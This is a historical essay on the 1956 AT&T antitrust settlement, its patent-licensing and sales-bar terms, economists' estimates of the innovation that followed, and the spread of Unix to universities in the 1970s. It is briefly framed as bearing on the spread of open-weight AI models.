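# Unix, the AT&T antitrust settlements and the spread of open-weight AI models

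## The Bell System, the 1949 antitrust suit and the terms of the 1956 settlement

Unix is an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer and lets other programs use it. Researchers at Bell Labs, the laboratory of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), began writing it in 1969. During the 1970s AT&T let universities have it with its source code for a nominal fee, and free successors such as Linux followed. People often credit Unix's spread to a 1956 antitrust settlement, in which AT&T accepted limits on the businesses it could enter and agreed to license its patents. How much the settlement contributed matters for judging whether legal limits on frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, would speed or slow the spread of open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine what it does, and an open-weight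 model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once people hold copies, the developer can no longer watch how they use the model or take it back, so the pace of the spread matters for safety oversight.

### The Bell System

AT&T began in 1885 as a subsidiary of Alexander Graham Bell's American Bell Telephone Company and became the parent company at the end of 1899. By the 1970s it was the largest company in the world, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. People called the group the Bell System. AT&T itself ran the long-distance lines, and twenty-two local operating companies connected homes and offices. Western Electric, the manufacturing subsidiary, made the telephones, cable and switching equipment, and also bought, stored, installed and repaired equipment for the operating companies. Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, did the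 research. AT&T and Western Electric each owned half of Bell Labs.

Subscribers paid one charge for the line and the telephone together, and were not allowed to attach anything else. AT&T enforced this rule even against the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep a conversation private. It fought the cup's maker before the regulator and then in court, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the title should say Western Electric).

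The law tolerated this arrangement because AT&T was a regulated common carrier. A common carrier agrees to carry goods or messages for any paying customer and to accept public control of its prices. The Communications Act of 1934 gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) control over interstate telephone prices, while state commissions supervised local service. Charges had to be just and reasonable, and the FCC could suspend a new charge, hold hearings on it and set a maximum or minimum. AT&T argued that the telephone was a natural monopoly, a service so costly to provide that only one firm could do it efficiently. It also argued that its above-cost rates for long-distance and business calls paid for cheap local and rural service.

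Western Electric made telephone rates hard to regulate. Regulators judged rates largely by the carrier's costs, and one large cost was the equipment that the operating companies bought from this sister firm. If Western Electric charged too much, subscribers would pay higher rates that looked justified, and regulators had no competitive price to compare against.

### The suit, and why the government settled for less

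On 14 January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric in the federal court in New Jersey under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. It alleged that they had monopolised the manufacture, distribution, sale and installation of telephone equipment. It asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three companies, make Western Electric give up its half of Bell Labs, and require AT&T to buy its equipment by competitive bidding and license its patents. Holmes Baldridge, who ran the department's general antitrust litigation and had been chief counsel to a federal investigation of the telephone industry in the 1930s, later told Congress that the complaint was largely his personal project. Not all the evidence supported the complaint, as California's utility regulator had just found Western Electric's prices 45 per cent below the average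 of independent manufacturers'.

Seven years later the government dropped nearly all of this. Much of what historians know about why comes from a 1959 report by a House of Representatives antitrust subcommittee. Judge Harold Greene retold its findings at length in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1982). The subcommittee was openly hostile to the settlement. The Justice Department refused to hand over its files, so the subcommittee worked from papers of AT&T, Western Electric, the Defense Department and the FCC.

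Those papers show a long campaign against the suit. In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Labs asked the secretary of defense, Robert Lovett, to help get the case suspended until the war ended. Lovett wrote to the attorney general in March, although nobody in his department had checked whether a trial would hinder war production. The attorney general refused to suspend the case. When Stanley Barnes took over the Antitrust Division under the new president, Dwight Eisenhower, he inherited 144 active cases and wanted to resolve as many as he could.

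In June 1953 the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, met AT&T's general counsel, T. B. Price, at a judicial conference in West Virginia. By Price's account, Brownell wanted some way "to get rid of the case" and thought the company could easily name practices to give up "with no real injury" to its business. Price wrote this down the following March, so it is one side's recollection from months later. Stronger evidence comes from July 1953, when Brownell received a letter from Charles Wilson, the new secretary of defense, warning that the loss of Western Electric would "effectively disintegrate the coordinated organization" behind critical defence projects. AT&T had drafted the letter and worded it to look as if the Defense Department had written it.

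The argument had some merit, regardless of who wrote it. AT&T was building missiles, managing the Sandia national weapons laboratory, and about to win a large contract for the SAGE air-defence system.

In the autumn of 1955 the Justice Department asked the FCC whether it thought Western Electric needed to be separated from AT&T. Bernard Strassburg, a staff lawyer, drafted a reply. According to History of Computer Communications, the commissioners struck out two of his paragraphs. In one he conceded that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as a competitive market would make them, and in the other he hinted that it lacked the resources to use its powers. AT&T had lobbied each commissioner individually. The FCC answered that it did not consider the separation essential.

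In exchange, the government got mainly patents. Judge Thomas Meaney approved the agreement on 24 January 1956, after a hearing whose transcript runs to six pages. It was a consent decree, a court order that both sides of a lawsuit accept as its settlement and that is enforceable like any other judgment. Nobody had testified, and AT&T admitted nothing. This form helped the company because, under American law, a private plaintiff can use a judgment that the government won at trial as evidence in its own antitrust suit, where it may collect triple damages, but cannot use a consent decree entered before any testimony.

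### The sales bar: Sections IV and V

Two sections of the judgment confined the Bell companies to the telephone business. Together they formed a sales bar, a rule that keeps a firm out of a line of business, so that it cannot sell what it has made there. The closest guide to their wording is Judge Vincent Biunno's 1981 opinion in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, in which he interpreted the judgment 25 years after Meaney signed it and summarised it section by section.

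Section IV dealt mostly with Western Electric. Its first part barred AT&T and Western Electric from manufacturing, for sale or lease, any equipment "of a type not sold or leased" to the Bell companies for use in common carrier service. Western Electric could therefore make switchboards, which the operating companies used, but not refrigerators. The exceptions were tools for making and installing permitted equipment, work for the federal government, by-products of reclaimed scrap, and the artificial larynx, a device that restores speech to people who have lost their voice. The second part barred Western Electric from any kind of business it did not carry on for the Bell companies.

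Section V applied to AT&T and its other subsidiaries, and it was much broader. They could engage in no business at all except furnishing common carrier communications services. A definition in Section II tied that phrase to services and facilities whose charges were "subject to public regulation under the Communications Act of 1934". Seven activities escaped the ban:

- services or facilities for the federal government;
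- experiments to test or develop new common carrier communications services;
- circuits for other communications carriers;
- private communications systems for customers who were already leasing them, for five years only;
- directory advertising, such as the Yellow Pages;
- advice and assistance to other carriers;
- "business or services incidental to the furnishing" of common carrier services.

The trade press missed most of this list. A week after the judgment, Broadcasting Telecasting's *IBM, AT&T Agree to Release Patents; RCA Licensing Setup May Be Next* gave government work as the only exception. For a research laboratory, the second and seventh items are the interesting ones. They let AT&T experiment with new services and do other things that were incidental to running a telephone network, though the judgment left the meaning of "incidental" to later argument. Both sections restricted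 business with outside customers, but neither limited what Bell Labs could invent or what the Bell companies could use themselves.

As a result of the settlement, AT&T could not enter the computer business. According to the Federal Judicial Center, AT&T's management did not consider this much of a concession at the time. Cleo Craig, the company's president, called the terms "severe", but in the same statement he welcomed the fact that manufacturing, research and telephone service would stay together.

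### The duty to license: Sections X, XI and XIV

Anthony Lewis (1956) reported the settlement on the front page of the *New York Times* under the headline *A.T.&T. Settles Antitrust Case; Shares Patents*. A patent is a government grant that lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited term, in return for publishing how it works. Even someone who independently invents the same thing needs the owner's permission. Sections X and XI of the settlement took away AT&T's power to refuse that permission by imposing a duty to license, a rule that obliges a firm to let others use its patents or technical information.

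The duty to license covered "any, some, or all existing and future Bell System patents", except those of one company, Teletypesetter. Licences were non-exclusive, so AT&T could not favour one applicant by shutting out the rest. Biunno observed at a hearing that AT&T had to grant a licence whether the applicant meant to use the patent in communications or for something entirely different. If AT&T and the applicant could not agree on a price, the court would set one.

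Accounts disagree about that price. According to the AcaWiki summary of Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, AT&T had to license all its patents royalty-free. According to the Federal Judicial Center and History of Computer Communications, licensees paid reasonable royalties. Both accounts are partly right. By Biunno's summary, licensees owed reasonable royalties, "subject to exception for some narrow categories". In 1956 Broadcasting Telecasting identified the patents exempt from royalties as those under the so-called B-2 agreement, by which, the Justice Department charged, AT&T, RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse had divided the electronics market among themselves. AT&T owned about 8,600 of these patents, including those on the transistor and the solar battery.

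The 1956 settlement made 8,600 patents available royalty-free, and AT&T described them as the result of seventy years of research. The group could still be called "narrow" if it included only patents that AT&T already held under the B-2 agreement in January 1956, and none that it obtained afterwards. A later request supports this reading. In 1980 a company that wanted Bell's patents on circuits for modems, the devices that send computer data over telephone lines, asked the New Jersey court to set a reasonable royalty, so the newer patents carried a charge. Anyone who used the free patents had to license its own patents to AT&T for a reasonable fee.

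Because a patent seldom tells a manufacturer everything it needs to build a product, Section XIV required AT&T and Western Electric to give patent licensees manufacturing drawings, specifications of materials and parts, and the requirements for assembly, wiring and acceptance tests. Recipients had to be domiciled in the United States and free of foreign control. AT&T could charge a reasonable fee, and could ask the licensee for similar information in return for payment. Government departments could restrict these disclosures on grounds of national security.

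The extent of AT&T's duty to give licensees technical information was unclear from the start. At the approval hearing, Judge Meaney asked only one substantive question, whether licensees would get "a general exposition of the know-how" in addition to the drawings and specifications. The government's lawyer said yes. AT&T read its obligation more narrowly, but its counsel said nothing. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House subcommittee, later told AT&T's counsel that his silence was "very much akin to deception on the court".

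It is also unclear how much difference the licensing clauses made. History of Computer Communications notes that AT&T already licensed its patents liberally and had made a special effort to teach other firms to make transistors. Economists have since measured innovation after 1956, and their results bear on this question.

### Software and the law that protects it

A judgment of this kind fits computer programs badly because they are neither circuits nor telephones. Knowing what a program is and how its owner can control it helps explain the poor fit.

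Programmers write source code, the human-readable text of a program, which another program translates into the numbers that the machine executes. Someone who has only the translated version can run the program but will struggle to see how it works or to repair it. Universities received Unix as source code, so competent readers there could study its design, fix faults, add features and adapt it to different computers.

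An operating system such as Unix manages a computer's hardware for other programs. It allocates the processor and memory among them, organises stored data into files, and keeps users of a shared computer from interfering with each other. Other programs depend on its conventions, so a program written for one operating system will not usually run on another without changes. An operating system with enough users therefore tends to attract more software, which attracts more users.

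Copyright is one of the two main legal means, besides patents, by which an owner can control a program. It forbids others to copy or adapt the source code without permission but lets them use the underlying ideas. An independent rewrite, a new program that does what another does without copying its source code, therefore does not infringe copyright, though it may infringe a patent. Copyright protection for programs was uncertain in the United States until Congress clarified the statute in 1980.

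A trade secret is information that has value because competitors do not know it. The law protects it only while the owner takes care to keep it secret, usually by having everyone who receives it sign a confidentiality agreement. The protection ends if the secret gets out or somebody works it out independently. AT&T relied heavily on trade secrecy. Under the university licences described in Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices*, the recipient could disclose the software, and the "methods and concepts" in it, only to employees and students who needed it for the permitted academic purposes.

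### Whether the judgment reached software

Biunno's summary of the judgment covers equipment, patents, drawings, distributors, accounting methods and scrap, but not computer programs. An AT&T lawyer deciding what to do with a program in the 1970s would have had to apply clauses written for other things.

The duty to license gave that lawyer little help, because the judgment's wording gave a university no clear right to the Unix source code. Sections X and XI covered patents, but AT&T kept Unix secret by contract. Section XIV was likelier to apply because it covered unpatented information, and one could argue that source code is to a program what a manufacturing drawing is to a switch. But only patent licensees were entitled to that information, and every item listed concerned manufacturing.

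The sales bar was more serious. Section IV was about equipment, but Section V covered "any business" outside common carrier communications, and selling operating systems is a business. AT&T's best answer would have been the exception for incidental business. Handing out copies for a nominal fee was less clearly a business, and even the people closest to the events were unsure. In an exchange on the Unix Heritage Society mailing list, the programmer Jon Steinhart, in *V7 Addendem [ really lawyers and AT&T consent decree ]* (2017), recalled that selling software had been "technically illegal" for AT&T, but said he did not know how the authorities would have viewed giving it away. Clem Cole, another Unix veteran, agreed that the company's behaviour was left over from the decree. These recollections from decades later are good evidence of what people around Unix believed, but they cannot establish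 what the decree's text required.

*The Business Evolution of the Unix System*, an insider's account, describes how Unix licensing fell to AT&T's patent licensing organisation, which was responsible for licensing intellectual property under the 1956 decree. Its managers typically handled four or five patent negotiations a year, each worth millions of dollars, and gave low priority to software that brought in no revenue.

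In 1981 the FCC and the Justice Department read Section V of the 1956 judgment in opposite ways. The FCC had decided that AT&T should offer telephone sets, data terminals and computerised services to the public through a separate subsidiary, without the usual tariffs (published schedules of charges), and it thought the judgment allowed this. The Justice Department argued that Section V forbade it, because the charges for a service without a tariff were not "subject to public regulation". AT&T risked breaking one order if it obeyed the other, so it asked the New Jersey court to decide.

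Biunno sided with AT&T. He reasoned that charges were subject to public regulation whenever the FCC had authority over them, and that the FCC could choose to regulate by relying on competition. He also rejected the idea that Section IV froze Western Electric's products as they stood in 1956, which would have kept it from making electronic switches and optical fibre. If the parties had meant that, he reasoned, they could easily have inserted the word "now". He used the smoke alarm to show how hard the categories were to apply. AT&T could probably offer one that called the fire station over the telephone line, but perhaps not one that only made a noise. He did not need to decide what "incidental" meant, but he remarked that it "does not always mean something one can do without".

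Even this generous reading would not have settled the matter for Unix, since the FCC did not regulate the price of an operating system and AT&T would still have had to rely on the word "incidental". The court vacated the ruling as moot six months later, because AT&T and the government had reached the 1982 settlement that freed the company to sell computers and software. During the 1970s, when the universities were asking for Unix, no court had ruled on software under the decree, so AT&T's lawyers had to decide for themselves what it allowed.

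## What licensing Bell's patents did to innovation after 1956

The judgment let American companies use Bell's patents, though it gave universities no clear right to a computer program. Watzinger and colleagues, four economists then based in Munich, tried to measure what inventors did with the patents. They circulated their results as a working paper in 2017 and published a revised version in 2020.

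The 1956 settlement freed 7,820 patents, according to a count based on a list of patent numbers printed in the House hearings of 1958. That was about 1.3 per cent of all unexpired American patents and somewhat fewer than the 8,600 that AT&T announced. The free licences did not extend to General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with Bell. Before 1956 Bell had usually charged between 1 and 6 per cent of the licensee's net sales price, and less if the licensee offered its own patents in return.

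### How the comparison works

A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, and the Patent Office has printed these citations on patents since 1947. An inventor who built on a free Bell patent still had to cite it, so citations from other companies give a rough count of the later inventions that built on Bell's.

The economists had to estimate how many citations Bell's patents would have received without the judgment. They used only the 4,731 Bell patents published before 1949, because Bell might have changed what it patented once the government sued. They matched 4,533 of these to 70,180 control patents, which had other owners but came from the same year and technology class and had the same number of citations in the five years before 1949.

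The table gives the average number of citations each patent received per year from other companies, calculated from Watzinger and colleagues' regression.

| | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

Patents attract fewer citations as they age, so both rows fall. If Bell's patents had lost as many citations as the matched ones, they would have received 0.179 − 0.064 = 0.115 a year. They actually received 0.135, which is 0.020, or about 17 per cent, more. That percentage is the working paper's headline figure.

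The gain is small in absolute terms, at 938 extra citations over six years for 7,820 patents, or about one for every eight. The estimate is also imprecise. Given the standard error, the gain could be anywhere from roughly 7 to 28 per cent. The economists valued the additional inventions at up to $5.7 billion in modern money, an upper limit that assumes nobody would have made any of them without the free patents.

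The two groups received almost identical numbers of citations until 1954. Bell's patents pulled ahead in 1955 and lost their lead by 1960, about when the average patent in the sample expired. The rise began a year before the judgment, probably because other companies expected compulsory licensing. AT&T had proposed it to the government in mid-1954, and the *New York Times* reported the negotiations in May 1955. Bell evidently expected the terms too, since from the first half of 1955 its pending applications took longer than other companies' to reach publication, and a patent published after the judgment could still earn royalties.

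### Who gained, and how far to trust the estimate

Most of the gain came from newcomers, which the economists defined as inventors or companies that had filed their first patent less than ten years before citing Bell and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. Citations from newcomers rose by 32 per cent, compared with a statistically insignificant 6 per cent from everyone else. This is probably because Bell had preferred to exchange licences, and new firms had few patents to offer.

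To check whether Bell's fields had just become more productive around 1955, the economists looked at General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already shared patents with Bell. The judgment gave these firms nothing new, and their citations to Bell did not rise. This check is limited because all four were large, established firms, and such firms hardly responded to the judgment even when they benefited from it.

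The estimate holds up better in other checks. It barely changes without the 491 Bell patents in computer-related categories, or without citations connected to IBM and RCA, which accepted their own licensing decrees in 1956 and 1958. Departing staff do not explain the rise, because Bell's former inventors and their collaborators cited its patents less after 1955, while inventors with no link to Bell cited them more.

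The claim that the gain lasted rests on a different comparison. The economists divided patents into 6,276 narrow technology subclasses, of which 1,209 contained a freed Bell patent. Other companies' applications in those subclasses ran about 25 per cent above the expected level between 1955 and 1960, and the gap kept growing. But it had opened in 1953, before AT&T made the government any offer. The economists point to the transistor, which Bell was already licensing. Bell had also patented in busy fields, which had more than four times as many applications as others even before 1955, so some of the later gap may be due to faster growth in those fields.

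The 2020 version by Watzinger and colleagues changed the emphasis more than the result. Its abstract gave no percentage and reported a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications. Extracts from the new appendix, which Steve Jenkin posted to a computing-history mailing list in *Background on Bell Labs and impact on patents* (2026), show the same count of 7,820 patents. However, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), citations to the two groups diverged in 1956, a year later than in the working paper, and the upper estimate of value became $5.8 billion.

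Even so, the 17 per cent estimate seems to have held up. Three of the four economists later repeated the 1956 estimate as a side exercise in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021). They followed the published design, counted from 1956 and left out everything related to the transistor. Their figures again imply a rise of about 17 per cent.

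### Why free patents did not open the telephone market

About 42 per cent of the freed patents were most likely to be used in telephone and telegraph equipment, the market at issue in the suit. To see whether the judgment helped there, Watzinger and colleagues sorted the citing patents by how likely manufacturers were to use them in telephone equipment, and repeated the estimate at each level. Nearly all the extra citations came from patents unrelated to telephones. The count of applications by subclass also shows a smaller gain in telecommunications, about half as large as elsewhere.

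The economists' explanation is that a rival could now copy Bell's designs but still had nobody to sell to. Western Electric made over 90 per cent of the country's telecommunications equipment, and the Bell operating companies bought from it and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told the House subcommittee that it was "rather a useless thing to be permitted to manufacture under patent" without a market. Stanley Barnes, the head of the Antitrust Division, had anticipated this in May 1954, when he called licensing at reasonable rates "only good window dressing" because Western Electric's position was already too strong for competitors to catch up.

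Bell's own patenting in the field shows no sign that telephone technology had run out of promising ideas. The 1984 break-up, when the operating companies left AT&T, also counts against that possibility. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates that American patenting in telecommunications then rose by 19 per cent relative to similar technologies, with companies outside the Bell System responsible for the increase. But the break-up came 28 years after the 1956 decree, when the industry was very different, so it supports the explanation without settling it.

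The 17 per cent is harder to interpret because the judgment changed two things at once outside telephones. It opened Bell's patents to other firms, and its sales bar guaranteed that Bell would stay out of the markets where those firms used them. Watzinger and colleagues attribute the gain to licensing because Bell was not active in those markets anyway. But a start-up building on Bell's technology may have invested more readily because it knew that the largest private corporation in the world could not enter its market, and their data cannot separate this effect from that of licensing.

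The sales bar does not seem to have reduced Bell's research. AT&T's research spending stayed at about 0.5 per cent of operating revenue from 1949 to 1960, while the staff of Bell Labs grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960. Because regulators based AT&T's prices on its costs, the company had little reason to cut research. Its research did shift toward telecommunications, which made up a growing share of its patents.

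### The transistor licences

In 1947, physicists at Bell Labs invented the transistor, a small device that switches and amplifies electric current. It replaced the bulky, unreliable vacuum tube and became the basic component of computers. Bell opened the transistor to other companies more than three years before the 1956 judgment, but people often cite it as the judgment's great success because it was Bell's most important invention and licensees adopted it so widely.

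According to PBS, Bell began offering licences late in 1951. Mark Burgess (2011), on his personal history site, says the offer came just after William Shockley received his patent on the junction transistor that September, and that the American military had agreed to licensees from any NATO country. The licences were non-exclusive, and each company paid a non-refundable $25,000 advance on royalties. Nagler and colleagues give the royalty as 5 per cent of a transistor's net selling price in 1950, cut to 2 per cent in 1953. Bell charged no royalties on hearing aids, in homage to Alexander Graham Bell's work on them.

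The fee also covered training. In April 1952, licensees sent engineers to a nine-day symposium that included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Bell published the material in books that engineers came to call "Ma Bell's cookbook".

Accounts differ on how many companies came to Bell's symposium. According to EEJournal, Bell's own history counts 26 American and 14 foreign licensees there, which matches the 40 companies in the Computer History Museum's *1952*. PBS's *Sharing the Technology* reports that only 26 companies paid the fee, including IBM and General Electric. The licence dates are more certain. Nearly every licence on AT&T's own list of early licensees, reproduced by EEJournal, dates from 1952. National Cash Register signed in March; Philips, Siemens & Halske, Pye and English Electric in April; and Telefunken in December.

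Small firms took licences too. Texas Instruments announced its licence in March 1952 and soon hired Gordon Teal, a transistor specialist, from Bell Labs. Sony, then a struggling young company, applied in 1953 and received its licence in 1954. Its pocket radio of 1957 sold more than 1.5 million units. Jack Kilby, later a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, took Bell's course while working as an engineer at Centralab, another licensee.

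The first round of licensing was complete about three years before the judgment. The judgment removed the remaining royalty on transistor patents already issued and turned Bell's licensing policy into an obligation.

Nagler and colleagues tested the effect of this by applying the matching method to 72 transistor patents. Citations jumped after the 1952 symposium to about 135 per cent above the level of the matched patents, and did not rise further when the royalty fell to zero in 1956. The size of the jump is unreliable because nothing else from those years really resembles the transistor. The 2017 working paper, which used a broader set of patents, had put it at 52 per cent. The timing is more convincing because it also appears when the economists compare citations to the same transistor patents from different groups of inventors. They conclude that access mattered more than price. The royalty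 had already dropped to 2 per cent, which may partly explain why removing it did not increase citations further.

Companies that attended a symposium increased their citations about sixfold relative to the control level, but there were few of them. About 60 per cent of the total gain came from companies that neither attended nor held one of the first licences. Many of these may have learned from Bell's books and published patents, though the economists lack a full record of who took a licence later.

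Bell's reasons for being so generous are harder to establish. Historians generally think that, with the government's suit pending, Bell's managers did not want to advertise their market power by charging high prices. According to PBS, Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, wanted to show that Bell shared its inventions willingly, and he believed that other laboratories would improve the transistor faster than Bell could alone. Jack Morton, who led the work on producing transistors, also made the second argument. Watzinger and colleagues think Bell would probably have been less accommodating without the suit, and Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, credited the 1949 suit with helping the semiconductor industry get started. That seems right, but there is no way to measure from a single case how much of the openness came from legal pressure and how much from Bell's own interest.

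### What patent citations miss

Citations record only patented inventions. The data therefore omit manufacturers that used Bell circuits in their products without patenting anything, and engineers who carried know-how to new employers. Patent examiners added some of the citations, so a citation does not prove that the inventor had learned from the earlier patent. The method also cannot distinguish inventions that would never have existed without the licensing from those that would only have arrived later, as Nagler and colleagues acknowledge in the case of the transistor.

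Software is the largest gap in the patent-citation evidence. Programmers of the period seldom patented their work, and AT&T protected Unix mainly as a trade secret. Someone who improved the Unix source code or independently rewrote it would normally have had no patent in which to cite Bell Labs. The 17 per cent figure also covers 1955 to 1960, and Bell Labs began Unix in 1969. Patents then lasted seventeen years from issue, so even the newest of the freed patents had expired by January 1973. Evidence about Unix has to come from AT&T's licences and the people who asked for them.

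## How Unix reached universities, 1973 to 1979

Unix grew out of Multics, an operating system that Bell Labs, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and General Electric began in 1964 to let many people use one large computer at the same time. AT&T withdrew from the project in the spring of 1969, according to Salus (2005), in *The Daemon, the GNU and the Penguin*, a history that draws on his interviews with the programmers. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, who had worked on Multics at Bell Labs, missed using it and wanted to try some of its ideas on a smaller scale.

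Management had turned down their request for a computer, so Thompson borrowed a PDP-7, a small Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computer that a speech research group had finished with. He, Ritchie and Rudd Canaday worked out how the system would store files. In August 1969, while his wife and one-year-old son were visiting family in California, Thompson gave himself a week each to write the core of the operating system, the shell (which reads a user's commands), the editor and the assembler (which translates a programmer's instructions into machine code). By the end of the month he could almost maintain the system using its own tools.

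The next machine, a DEC PDP-11, cost $60,000. Clem Cole writes in *UNIX* that the group had to scrounge the money, though he knew of this second-hand, as he was a student and programmer at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1970s. Kelty (2008) explains in *Two Bits*, a study of free software, that the researchers won the machine by promising tools for formatting text, mainly patent applications. Cole adds that Bell's patent licensing office, which later issued the Unix licences, was an early user of the system. By late 1973 Thompson and Ritchie had rewritten Unix in C, a programming language Ritchie had developed. This made the source code easier to read and, with some work, to move to other kinds of computer.

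### The requests for copies

In October 1973 Thompson and Ritchie presented Unix to several hundred people at a symposium at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, and members of the audience immediately asked for copies. They reached a much larger audience in July 1974 with a paper in *Communications of the ACM*, a journal that computer scientists everywhere received. Mike O'Dell, then an undergraduate at the University of Oklahoma, told Salus that he threw the issue on a colleague's desk and asked how so many people could have been wrong for so long.

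That same month Hendrik-Jan Thomassen, a student from Nijmegen in the Netherlands, visited Bell Labs. His university had a PDP-11 like Thompson's, and he could see that Unix got far more work out of the machine than DEC's software did. He asked who in Europe was using it. Thompson took him to a librarian who kept the record of licences, and the closest users they found were in London and Tel Aviv. The University of Nijmegen licensed Unix that December.

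### The licence and its price

Salus writes that, because of the requests, AT&T's lawyers had to decide whether an operating system was part of "common carrier communications services", the only business the 1956 judgment allowed the company, and whether AT&T was obliged to distribute it. They decided that Bell Labs should supply Unix to academic and research institutions for the cost of the tape and shipping.

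Western Electric issued the licences. *Send me your UNIX license agreements!* (Archibald, 2025) lists four that survive from the 1970s. The University of California's took effect on 1 December 1973 and was free. Nijmegen's, a year later, cost $150, and the Catholic University of Leuven paid $190 in September 1977. Cole's memory of a $150 charge for copying the tape matches the Nijmegen fee. Kelty gives a range of $150 to $800 for the years up to about 1982, but the $800 charge that Ritchie describes on his Bell Labs page dates from February 1984.

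Sources disagree more about what companies paid. In his memoir Cole remembers "a few thousand dollars", but a 1975 memo gives a much higher price and is probably the better guide. Programmers at the University of Illinois circulated it to discuss connecting Unix to the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the Internet. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Western Electric "Research Unix" License Contacts* quotes the memo's prices as $150 for universities and "unfortunately" $20,000 for everyone else. The magazine *BYTE* also gave $20,000 as the company price in 1983, looking back at the Sixth Edition of 1975. The contributor was still looking for a signed commercial contract from 1975, so this evidence does not include an actual licence.

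Both prices are best understood alongside the cost of the computer. According to Cole, a PDP-11 just large enough to run Unix cost $50,000 to $150,000 in 1977, including disks and tape drives.

| | Fee | Share of a $50,000 machine | Share of a $150,000 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | $150 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Company | $20,000 | 40% | 13% |

Any university that could afford a PDP-11 could easily have paid more for Unix, since even a fee ten times as high would have added at most 3 per cent to the cost of the cheapest suitable model. The nominal price probably mattered less to universities than getting the source code and being able to obtain a licence with little trouble. For a company, the $20,000 fee was a serious expense. Cole never found the commercial fee more than a small hurdle, but he remembered it as a few thousand dollars, which he says was about what DEC charged for its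 own operating systems.

The academic licence covered only "educational and academic purposes", so a university needed a commercial licence to use Unix for administration or other ordinary computing. Cole (2018), in *Thoughts on UNIX Licensing vs UNIX Technology*, recalls that he and a fellow programmer, Dan Klein, went on strike to make Carnegie Mellon buy a commercial licence. He dates the purchase to 1978 and believes that no university had bought one before.

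### Secrecy

The secrecy terms let researchers change the system freely within their own university, but barred them from publishing any part of it or using it to make a commercial product. Ritchie recalled that the ban on disclosing the system's "methods and concepts" made some university lawyers uneasy. He found the ban a bit peculiar, since he and Thompson had already published the concepts in *Communications of the ACM*.

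In its agreement with Leuven, AT&T tried to define precisely what it owned. An appendix, partly reproduced on KU Leuven's museum page (2015), listed every file and program under licence, including the games.

Universities enforced the secrecy in different ways. At Carnegie Mellon, students who needed the source code for the operating systems course signed a one-page agreement with the university to protect AT&T's property, and could then read the code freely. Cole had not heard of another school that did this, and his impression was that anyone at MIT or Purdue with a reason to see the code could get access.

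### What the lawyers feared

AT&T also refused to support the system once it had delivered the tape. Ritchie wrote in *The UNIX Time-sharing System*, a retrospective he first presented in January 1977, that the licence "explicitly excludes maintenance". Salus sums up the policy as four rules: no advertising, no support, no bug fixes, and payment in advance. Users said AT&T had "abandoned" Unix on their doorstep.

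Participants attribute this policy to fear of another antitrust suit. In the exchange with Steinhart, Cole recalled that AT&T's senior managers, from the chief executive down, "were terrified of another anti-trust case". In his memoir he says that they did not want a court to think the company was in the computer business, and so avoided any dealings with users after delivery. The fear was reasonable, as the Justice Department did file a new suit in November 1974. It also fits the policy, because a firm that answers customers' questions and sends them corrections looks a lot like a computer company. But support also costs money, and the managers of the patent licensing organisation gave low priority to software that earned nothing, so they might have refused to provide support even without the fear of a suit.

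People who remember the policy disagree about what AT&T thought the judgment required. Cole believes it obliged the company to license Unix to anyone who asked. Steinhart recalled that the company could not legally sell software, a rule that would not have forced it to give anyone a copy. *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars* (Salus, 2015) describes Unix as a "telecommunications support tool" covered by the judgment's exception for experiments with new communications services. That exception allowed AT&T to develop Unix, but it does not explain why universities could have it.

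None of these accounts comes from a lawyer who made the decision. In 2019 David Brock, who directs the Computer History Museum's work on software, asked the Unix Heritage Society's mailing list who had chosen the cheap educational licence. Cole (2019) replied in *Western Electric "Research Unix" License Contacts*, repeating that the 1956 judgment had required it and naming Al Arms as the licence's author and administrator, but he did not cite a document.

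AT&T charged businesses $20,000 for a Unix license, which it would not have done if it had thought the judgment forbade it to earn anything from software. Its lawyers seem to have treated Unix much like a patent, as something AT&T could license for a fee but not market or service. This does not show whether the judgment required that treatment.

### How users came to support each other

Computer users had formed groups since the 1950s, when IBM's customers started one. DEC's customers first met in 1961, and many manufacturers sponsored such groups. Unix users were unusual because they had no supplier to turn to. AT&T would not help them, and DEC was reluctant to, since Unix competed with the operating systems and compilers that it sold. But Unix users had the source code, so a competent programmer who found a fault could often repair it. Every other site probably had the same fault, and swapping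 repairs took less work than having each site make its own.

Mel Ferentz of Brooklyn College and Lou Katz of Columbia University, who had received one of the first tapes, used a list of names from Thompson to call a meeting of Unix users in New York on 15 May 1974. About twenty people came. They described their installations, heard Thompson speak and exchanged hints about Unix and DEC's hardware. Ferentz started a newsletter, *UNIX News*, in July 1975, and Thompson added a note to the Sixth Edition's installation instructions telling new users to send Ferentz their names and addresses. The group later became the USENIX Association.

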